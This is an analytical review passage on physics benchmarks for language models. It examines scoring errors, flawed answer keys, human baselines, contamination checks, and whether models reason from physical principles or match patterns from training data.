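The correction moves QvQ-72B from below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (34.69%) to above it. Most of the step-level averages are also off, but by only about a point. For example, DeepSeek-R1's should be 72.3% instead of 73.3%. The PhysReason project page repeats the uncorrected figures, and in January 2026 it still listed only the original results. These errors don't affect the main finding. The abstract of the version published at ACL in July 2025 gives the same range for the best model, from 75.11% on knowledge problems to 31.95% on hard ones.

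Yang's newer results are scored differently, so Qwen3-VL-32B's 25.1% does not show a decline from DeepSeek-R1's 56.75%. Yang gives no partial credit, and changing only the judge, to Qwen3-32B, raises Qwen3-VL-32B's score to 62.2%.

A strong model's surprisingly low PhysReason score may also be due mostly to the test settings. When Yang first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with default settings, its responses averaged fewer than 200 characters. On problems with several parts, it often failed to put a final answer in a box, and the judge marked these responses wrong. Yang therefore reran the model with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the same as for the open models.

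*TIRE* uses 541 text-only, single-answer PhysReason questions, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. PhysReason has only 228 problems without diagrams, so *TIRE* must either count sub-questions separately, which is more lenient than Yang's scoring, or include problems with their diagrams removed, which may make some questions impossible to answer. Either way, its scores would not be comparable with the original ones.

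### PhysUniBench

The abstract of the February 2026 version gives GPT-5's 51.6% as its headline result, but the best open-ended score in the paper is GPT-5.2's 59.7%. Wang and colleagues tested several generations of OpenAI models with the same questions and grader:

| Model | Open-ended score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% |
| o3 | 38.4% |
| o4-mini | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7% |

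GPT-5.2 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o. Comparing scores across the two versions of the paper would exaggerate the progress, because GPT-4o's open-ended score rose from 20.9% in the earlier version to 31.2% in the revised one.

The latest result, Gemini-3.8-flash's 37.5% from November 2026, is lower, but it covers only 1,024 of the problems, so it doesn't show that the model is worse than GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues also tested the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, but only on PhysAlign. It would probably beat 59.7% on PhysUniBench, since it scored between 79% and 95% on expert-corrected versions of other physics benchmarks.

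### What a human baseline needs

None of the three benchmarks includes a human score in its main results, so readers can't tell whether a score of 59.7% on PhysUniBench is better or worse than a physics student's.

A fair comparison would require people to attempt the same questions as the models, with the same grader and known limits on time and tools. The results would also have to include a typical person's score, because taking the best answer to each question from a group usually gives a higher score than any one member's.

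Existing exam results can't fill this gap. Olympiads publish contestants' marks for a whole exam, but OlympiadBench splits the exam into separate items. PhysReason includes estimated solving times but doesn't record how many students solved each problem.

In 2025, human experts solved 61.9% of the problems in *PHYBench*, compared with 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts may no longer lead, since GPT-5.6-Sol later scored about 90% on a corrected part of the benchmark.

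### Medals at physics olympiads

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem in HiPhO by keeping whole exam papers together. They give each model a mark for each paper and compare it with the marks that human contestants needed for a medal. The PhyArena website ranks models by the number of gold medals they win across the 13 olympiads from 2024 and 2025, then by silver and bronze. It breaks ties with the score on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO).

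In the original HiPhO results, the leading closed reasoning models won between 6 and 12 golds, while most open multimodal models reached bronze at best. Two months later, in *P1*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an open model that won 12 golds out of 13, including one at IPhO 2025. Several of the model's developers, including Yu, had also helped to build HiPhO.

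*Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a system that gives a language model tools for analysing images and reviewing answers. It scored 23.5 out of 30 on the IPhO 2025 theory exam, which would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants and above the median gold medallist.

These medals are for theory only. The IPhO also has an experimental exam, worth 20 of its 50 points, in which contestants handle equipment and take measurements. The theory exam has three long problems, so a rank on one year's paper depends heavily on a few questions. An olympiad marker could also be stricter than HiPhO's LLM judge, which gives full marks for any correct final answer.

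Even so, the results are hard to dismiss, because the medal thresholds come from real contestants and the models did well on many exam papers. By comparison, the results of PhysElite, a benchmark from August 2026, look surprising.

### PhysElite and its low scores

Xu and colleagues built PhysElite from the training materials of 15 students who had won first prizes in physics competitions. The materials included textbooks, handouts, past papers and private exam sets. After removing duplicates, they had 11,586 problems, all with diagrams and worked solutions. The team tested 18 models in both Chinese and English, without tools.

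The table shows the published scores of six models and the students. The overall answer scores don't match the scores for the five subjects, so the third column recalculates them, weighting each subject by its number of problems:

| | Answer-level | Recalculated | Step-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7% | 31.6% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| o3-mini (no diagrams) | 26.2% | 24.0% | 43.9% |
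| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 21.4% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8% | 19.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 8.7% | 25.0% |
| Students | 48.5% | 47.6% | 65.2% |

The difference is only one to three points and doesn't change the order. The larger question is why the best model gets only a third of the answers right when others win olympiad gold medals.

One reason is that PhysElite keeps all the parts of a problem in one item, and the judges may mark an answer correct only if every part is correct. A model that solves eight parts out of ten would get most of the marks at an olympiad, but here its answer is marked wrong. The step-level scores, which are closer to olympiad marking, are much higher.

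Another likely reason is flawed questions and answer keys. Xu and colleagues print six full sample problems, and at least four have a defect that could cost a good solver the mark:

- **A laser and a prism.** The task is to find the sideways force F_y on a small glass prism that has moved a distance y₀ from the centre of a laser beam. The key gives F_y = −(hwI₀/c) y₀ (1 − y₀/2h) sin θ, where h and w are lengths, I₀ is the peak intensity of the beam, c is the speed of light and θ is the angle by which the light bends. But hwI₀/c is already a force, so multiplying it by the length y₀ gives the wrong units. The key has lost a factor of 1/(2h), which is still there in an earlier line of the worked solution.
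- **A CD-ROM spectrometer.** The solver has to split the light from a lamp with a CD-ROM and measure how a sensor responds to each colour. This is a laboratory experiment, which a language model can't carry out.
- **A cat's eyes.** The task is to estimate a distance from a photograph and a graph to within about 20%. The worked solution accepts anything from 10 to 17 cm, but the judges' instructions allow an error of only 5%, which is 12.35 to 13.65 cm.
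- **Three masses on spiral tracks.** The masses attract each other and slide inwards until they have halved their distance from the centre. The worked solution treats this as a straight fall. The track makes a full turn on the way in, so each mass travels about nine times as far.

The judges also see the worked solution, so they may sometimes overlook a faulty key. The team checked 800 random problems and found no errors in the transcription, translation or solution steps. That result is hard to reconcile with the prism problem, whose solution is inconsistent from one line to the next. The checkers followed the team's own procedure, and comparing a transcript with its source can't reveal a mistake in the source. An independent audit would be more convincing, but no one has published one. Six samples are too few to estimate how many of the 11,586 problems are flawed.

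The way the team ran the models may be a third reason, because OpenAI's o3-mini beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro even though it is older and received no diagrams. Diagrams are unlikely to have confused GPT-5.2, because its score rose by 2.7 points when it received extra ones. A limit on response length or the amount of reasoning could have lowered the newer models' scores, as the default settings did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PhysReason. Xu and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the model settings, but it gives the prompts and the rules on tools without mentioning these limits.

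### How good are the students?

Flawed answer keys should lower the students' scores too, since the same judges marked their answers. Flawed keys could therefore explain the low scores more easily than the students' lead of about 15 points over Grok-4.2. However, the comparison favours the students in another way.

Two or three students attempted each problem, and Xu and colleagues kept only the best result. The 48.5% is therefore closer to a pass@2 or pass@3 score than to the average of individual students. If each student solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n students solves it is

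1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 48.5% gives p = 28% for two students and 20% for three. The students' successes are unlikely to be independent, because some problems are easy for everyone. If they all solved the same problems, the average student would also score 48.5%. The true average is between 20% and 48.5%, so Grok-4.2's score of 33.7% could be above or below it. The team could show which by publishing the average over all the students' attempts.

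The conditions also varied. Some answers are first attempts from the students' training archives, and Xu and colleagues don't say how long those attempts took or whether the students could use books. For problems missing from the archives, 15 more students worked alone with a calculator but no books, for at most 45 minutes per problem. Participants answered about 2,000 problems each on average. Even at 20 minutes per problem, that would take more than 650 hours, so most answers probably come from the archives.

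The students whose materials went into the benchmark did not take part in the baseline, and the timed group skipped any problem they remembered seeing. But some of the problems are well known. The prism problem is from the 1993 IPhO and another sample, about water sloshing in a Swedish lake, is from the 1984 IPhO, and students who train for olympiads often practise on old papers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with common types of problem may have helped the students, so 48.5% applies to trained contestants, not to physics students in general.

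## Physics reasoning or pattern matching

A model can solve a physics problem by working from the laws of physics or by adapting the solution to a similar problem in its training data. Its answer and derivation may look the same either way, so researchers can tell the difference only with problems where the two approaches lead to different results.

### How the two differ

In a 1981 study, the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as springs or inclined planes. The PhD students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, so a spring problem and an inclined plane problem could both go under conservation of energy.

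The same distinction applies to models. A model that reasons chooses principles based on the structure of a situation and checks that they apply, while one that matches patterns finds a problem that looks similar and reuses its solution.

In the two-ball problem, the balls stick together and lose ¼mv² of mechanical energy. If they bounced apart elastically, the loss would be zero, but a pattern matcher would probably still answer ¼mv² because the problem would look almost the same. If a railway wagon rolled into an identical one and coupled to it, the loss would again be ¼mv². A reasoner should find this version no harder than the original, even though it looks quite different.

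Skilled people rely on patterns too. A physicist who sees two objects collide and stick together thinks of momentum at once, without considering alternatives, so recognising a familiar type of problem isn't a sign of weak reasoning. Relying on a pattern is a weakness when the solver chooses it by how the problem looks or doesn't check that it fits. A model may also reason about some problems and match patterns in others, so a test can only show which it tends to do.

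Researchers have run few of the relevant tests on OlympiadBench, PhysReason or PhysUniBench:

| Test | What would suggest pattern matching | Run on the three benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Higher scores on problems the model has seen | Partly: overlap with one training set |
| Altered problems | Lower scores after a change in numbers, conditions or laws | Apparently not |
| Difficulty profile | Scores that follow familiarity more than difficulty | Partly: scores by level, but none for students |
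| Unpublished problems | Low scores | No, since all three are public |
| Remaining failures | Valid results used where they don't apply | Only with older models |
| Open research | Little progress without a solution to adapt | No, since every item has a known answer |

### Contamination

Yang searched for questions from the three benchmarks in SciInstruct, a public training set with about 42,000 English physics and chemistry problems. A comparison of five-word sequences flagged nothing. Yang then used vectors, as in OlympiadBench's duplicate search, to look for problems with similar meanings, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which pairs were the same problem, even if reworded or with different numbers.

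| Benchmark | Questions | Similar pairs | Near-duplicates | Share of questions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench physics (English) | 692 | 130 | 15 | 2.2% |
| PhysReason | 1,200 | 2,687 | 36 | 3.0% |
| PhysUniBench (English) | 1,022 | 1,027 | 22 | 2.2% |

Even if a model answered all of these questions from memory and would otherwise have failed them, its score would rise by at most 3 percentage points.

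The true overlap is probably larger. Across the six test sets Yang checked, 53 of the 134 near-duplicates had similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.87, just above the 0.85 cut-off, so more probably fall below it. SciInstruct is also a tiny part of what a large model trains on. Test questions can easily get into training data. Yang's own training collection included PhysReason as a source, and a later check removed 804 problems, most because they matched PhysReason.

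Overlap gives a model the chance to memorise a question, but doesn't show that it has done so. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a version of Zheng and colleagues' completion test that checks whether the model's continuation contains the correct answer, rather than the original wording. For example, a tester might cut off the two-ball problem before it says that the balls stick together. If the model still gave an energy loss of ¼mv², that would suggest it had memorised the problem. No results of this test seem to have been published for the three benchmarks, although it would take little compute to run.

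Another approach is to compare scores on well-known and less well-known problems. Yang collected 500 olympiad problems, called PhysOlym-A, of which 499 do not appear in the public datasets that Yang checked. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, most models did much worse on them than on OlympiadBench:

| Model | OlympiadBench physics (English) | PhysOlym-A | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.9% | 13.2% | 40.7 |
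| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.3% | 8.0% | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.4% | 12.2% | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.4% | 33.4% | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 19.5% | 0.2 |

Memorisation would produce roughly this pattern. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, had the least opportunity to train on OlympiadBench, and its score hardly changes. But the models may have seen the PhysOlym-A problems too, since these come from olympiad archives and training handouts, many of which have been online for years. The drop could also have other causes. The PhysOlym-A problems may be harder, and the judge couldn't grade about 14% of them because the reference solution was a marking rubric or a figure.

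Newly written problems make a cleaner comparison only until their answers become public. GPT-5.6-Sol scored about 90% on the corrected part of *PHYBench*, but the answers are public and it could have seen them in training. It also scored 87.5% on the corrected CritPt challenges, whose official answers are secret, so it can't have memorised them.

Ansari and colleagues' audit of six benchmarks allows a rougher comparison. GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected scores average 92% on the three sets of exercise-style problems and 84% on the three written by experts. The expert-written problems are more advanced, which could easily explain the 8-point difference, although the model also had tools for those problems. If its success depended mainly on having already seen the questions, the difference should be much larger.

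Older models show larger gaps. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites results from the science benchmark SciEval, where GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the public physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. The paper attributes the gap to contamination, though the generated questions may also have been harder.

Tests using translated problems give conflicting evidence on whether models merely recall answers. *QuantumBench* (2025), which adapts quantum physics questions from course materials, found very similar scores in English and Japanese and concluded that the models weren't merely recalling answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on Estonian olympiad problems in their original language than in English. Equal scores don't rule out memorisation either, because a model might learn an answer in one language and recall it in another.

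### Changing the numbers

If a model has memorised an answer, changing the numbers in the question should reveal this. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a program to change the numbers in 100 problems, and counted a problem as solved only if the model answered every version correctly to within 1%. All 15 models scored lower by this rule than on the original problems, by an average of 22.5 points. The researchers concluded that the models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

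The scoring rule itself lowers scores because a model must solve all three released variations of a problem to get credit. If a model solves each variation 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves all three only 42% of the time (0.75³). Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode scored 75% on the original problems and 53% under the stricter rule, above the 42% that independent errors would give. Errors on versions of the same problem are unlikely to be independent, so the alterations themselves may cause some of the drop. The average accuracy on single altered versions would show how much.

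The altered problems may also contain faults. Nine of the 15 models scored between 50% and 55% under the stricter rule, but ranged from 12.5% to 43% on the harder problems in *ABench-Physics*. If the program sometimes generated impossible values or wrong answers, every model would fail those problems, and models of very different ability could get similar scores.

*EngiBench* (2025), which tests engineering problems, found a smaller effect. Changing the wording or numbers lowered average accuracy on its multi-step problems from 66.6% to 61.6%. Rewriting the problems as pure mathematics raised it to 79.2%. The models therefore had more trouble turning a description into equations than handling changes to the wording or numbers. In physics, a solver chooses which principles to apply while turning the description into equations.

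Changing the numbers in a problem is a weak test of reasoning, because a model that has only memorized the formula can plug in the new numbers and get the right answer. To detect pattern matching, researchers have to change the problem so that the old formula no longer works.

### Changing the conditions or the laws

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, a third team, did this with theoretical physics papers. In 63 problems, models had to derive published results. In another 43, the researchers had changed a condition from the source paper, so the models had to work out which arguments still held and find new ones where they didn't. These are the shares of problems that four of the five models solved completely:

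| Model | Published results | Changed conditions | Changed conditions, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3% | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.1% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.0% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52.4% | 18.6% | 39.5% |

Without tools, the strongest model did slightly better on the changed problems than on the published results, while Qwen3.7-Max lost about two thirds of its score. Weaker models may depend more on known derivations, or they may do worse only because the changed problems are longer. The two sets contain different problems, and the changed ones have more parts on average (5.2 against 4.4), all of which must be correct. GLM-5.2 also failed to give a final answer to six of the changed problems.

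Among the problems that models answered both with and without tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. A computer algebra program can correct a coefficient, but it doesn't check whether the model's assumptions still hold.

One published example also makes the test easier than it could be. It deals with matrices whose eigenvalues merge in pairs. In the changed problem, two pairs merge at the same point, where the calculation for a single pair no longer works. But the problem statement warns against assuming that the single-pair result still holds. The model has to find the new result but doesn't have to notice that the old one fails, and noticing this is much of what separates a reasoner from a pattern matcher.

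*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests models in invented worlds with different laws of physics. The model has to infer those laws from the world's phenomena, express them, use them to make predictions and review the result. If it applies real laws instead, it is probably relying on what it has memorised.

The two-ball problem shows how such a change works. The usual height from which ball A has to fall is H = v²/2g. In an invented world, the ball's weight might be mkh, where h is its height above the table and k is a constant. Its potential energy at height H is then ½mkH², and conservation of energy gives

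½mkH² = ½mv²

so H = v/√k. A model that writes v²/2g is reciting. A physicist might notice that this weight behaves like the force of a spring and reuse the formula for a spring's energy. That is also a pattern, but one based on the structure of the problem. Failure on such a test is harder to interpret than success, because a model may simply have misunderstood the invented world.

*PHYBench* made small changes to the reasoning process instead of the question. These changes had a large effect on chat models, which answer without extended reasoning. This suggests that the chat models were continuing the text more than checking it. Newer reasoning models may behave differently, since they can review their own work.

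### When medium problems are harder than hard ones

On PhysElite, the students' scores fell steadily from easy to medium to hard problems, but Xu and colleagues found that most of the 18 models did worst on the medium ones. Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored over 10 points higher on the hard problems than on the medium ones. Only the scores of Grok-4.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell steadily, as the students' did.

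Xu and colleagues think this comes from training on olympiad problems. Many of the hard problems resemble official olympiad papers, while the medium ones come from daily practice material that models are less likely to have seen. If they are right, familiarity affects these models' performance more than difficulty does, as one would expect of pattern matchers. The Swedish lake problem from the 1984 IPhO fits this explanation, since it has the highest difficulty rating, 7, and models have had many chances to see its solution.

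Flawed answer keys could produce a similar pattern if they were more common among the medium problems. This is plausible, since a practice handout probably gets less checking than an olympiad paper. Faulty keys would lower the students' scores too, but those scores could still fall steadily as difficulty increased if the students found the hard problems much harder. The students may also have had an advantage on badly worded questions, because they had trained on similar material and might know which convention the author meant, while a model would have to guess.

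The difficulty labels are another possible cause. Some come from the original sources, and experts assigned the rest, partly based on solution length and the number of tokens a model needed. A 5 from one source may therefore not match a 5 from another. The boundaries between levels are also unclear, because the paper's main text classes level 3 as easy and its appendix classes it as medium. Random labelling mistakes are a less likely explanation. In a relabelling of 800 problems, only seven ratings differed by two or more levels, and random mistakes would blur the difference between medium and hard problems, not reverse it.

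Comparing problems within the hard group could test whether training explains the results. If models do much better on official olympiad problems than on equally hard problems from private exam sets, the reason is probably that they saw the olympiad problems, or similar ones, in training.

PhysReason and PhysUniBench don't show the same reversal. On PhysReason, every model does worse as the solutions get longer, which a constant error rate per step could explain. On PhysUniBench, most models' scores fall from Level 1 to Level 5. But neither benchmark has student scores by level, and both define difficulty differently from PhysElite, so their results can't confirm or refute the explanation.

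### Unpublished research problems

The surest way to prevent recall is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such problems for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravitation. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and would take someone in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The team converted symbolic answers into hard-to-guess numbers to avoid disputes over equivalent formulas.

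The models ran as agents, which means that they could write and run programs, and they received no hints. Each agent attempted the problems once with access to the web and once without:

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
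| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web access cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, by Chung, Gao and colleagues (February 2025), had also tested models on new problems, and the models failed to solve most of the research-level ones.

Many of the 50 problems are altered versions of published calculations, so they also test whether a model can adapt a method. One is about the Page time, a time scale in the study of how information escapes from black holes. A published paper does a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem requires the answer in four dimensions. An author of that paper needed about a day to adapt the equations and solve them numerically. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as a pattern matcher would. GPT-6 Astra got the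 right answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem. It used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of the ones in the question, but only when it had web access. Finding a similar problem apparently made the error more likely.

Some problems depend on formulas or notation from a particular paper, which a person would have to look up. The difference between the two columns is still small, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But memorising the paper isn't enough to solve these problems, since Gemini and GLM had the right paper for the Page time and still got the wrong answer.

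Some answers may have leaked, because a few contributors used AI tools while solving their own problems. The correction of the answer key may also have favoured GPT-6 Astra. The team first marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions and the model turned out to be right. If the experts checked less carefully where the model agreed with them, shared errors could remain. Each agent had only one run per setting, but even allowing for chance, 49 out of 50 implies a success rate of roughly 90% or more on problems of this kind.

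This is strong evidence against the simplest form of pattern matching, in which a model reproduces a stored solution. It is weaker evidence of originality, because known techniques are enough to solve these problems. The one problem that no model solved reverses the usual task by giving a curve and asking for a differential equation that produces it. Its intended solution also departs somewhat from the wording of the question.

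### What GPT-5.6-Sol still gets wrong

After Ansari and colleagues corrected the six benchmarks in their audit, 462 questions remained. GPT-5.6-Sol failed at least three of four attempts on 45 of them, 19 of which came from HLE-Physics.

The clearest case of pattern matching comes from a problem about an exploding projectile. An explosion pushes the fragments apart with forces that cancel, so their centre of mass continues along the original path while they are all in the air. If two equal fragments land at the same moment, the point halfway between them is where the projectile would have landed. In all four attempts, the model applied this kind of argument to the landing positions, even though the fragments can land at different times.

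A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a projectile is moving horizontally at 10 m/s, 20 m above the ground, when it breaks into two equal pieces. Without the explosion, it would land 2 seconds later and 20 m further on (taking g as 10 m/s²). If the explosion sends one piece straight down at 15 m/s relative to the original motion and the other straight up at the same speed:

- the lower piece lands after 1 second, 10 m away
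- the upper piece lands after 4 seconds, 40 m away

The average of the two distances is 25 m, not 20 m. The centre-of-mass result is correct, but it applies to positions at a single instant, and the two landings happen at different times.

In another problem, three of the four attempts had the wrong sign because they copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity, for which the sign is correct. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same kind of mistake when they used five-dimensional formulas in four dimensions.

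Sometimes the model answered a slightly different question. In a quantum field theory problem, it correctly found the symmetry factors 48, 16 and 128. The question required their sum, 192, but all four attempts gave the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128. Physicists usually divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so the model may have defaulted to the familiar step of adding reciprocals. It may also have taken "symmetry factor" to mean the reciprocal itself, as some physicists do. A difference in convention is less likely to explain the error in a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, where all four attempts used the wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded.

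The model also overlooked special cases. It accepted a claim that a system is superconducting, but the question allows the case where electrons can't move between sites, and in that case the claim is false. In a CritPt problem, it left out the complex phase of some quantities, and in one attempt it explicitly assumed they were real. Leaving out the phase can change the sign of the result.

These errors match the definition of pattern matching fairly well, because the model applied a relevant result without checking its conditions. They don't show how often this happens, since Ansari and colleagues don't count each type of error and chose questions that the model had mostly failed. The model presumably had to check conditions on many of the other 417 questions too, and did so correctly. People also make such mistakes, and a good physics student could get a question about an exploding projectile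 wrong.

### Open research problems

Unlike benchmark questions, open research problems have no known answer and may not be solvable with known methods. Ansari and colleagues gave several such problems in theoretical physics to agents based on GPT models, using the kind of set-up that had worked on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and didn't fully solve any of the physics problems.

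Other researchers have obtained new results with AI. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues studied quantities that describe how gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, scatter off each other. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) cites their paper as an example of research that used language models to suggest formulas or hypotheses. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff reported another result in *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery* (2026).

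These successes don't contradict the failed attempts. Ansari and colleagues describe the work by Brenner and others as relying on expert guidance or outside verification, while their own agents were meant to solve whole problems. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures, so published results can't show how often AI succeeds. Ansari and colleagues don't name the problems they tried, so it's hard to compare their difficulty with that of the problems AI helped solve.

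Suggesting a formula is a form of pattern recognition. A physicist may work out the first few cases, notice a regularity and guess the general rule. The guess becomes a result only after someone proves it or checks it against known physics. A system that spots patterns well can therefore contribute to research even if it sometimes applies them wrongly, as long as someone or something else catches the mistakes.

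Chandra and colleagues suggest why agents do so well on calculations but haven't produced a breakthrough in theoretical physics. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a research project. Before that, a physicist has to choose a question and turn it into a calculation. If the problem is too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is still interesting. In the team's experience, agents are poor at changing direction like this and tend to propose problems physicists find dull. The team acknowledges that it hasn't measured this and that others' experience may differ.

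Failing to solve an open problem is weak evidence of pattern matching, since capable physicists also fail to solve such problems, sometimes for decades. More detailed records of the failed attempts would help show why an agent failed. It may have kept applying known methods after they had stopped working, which would be the same mistake as with the exploding projectile. Or it may have recognised that the methods didn't apply but been unable to find a new one, which would put it in the same position as the physicists.
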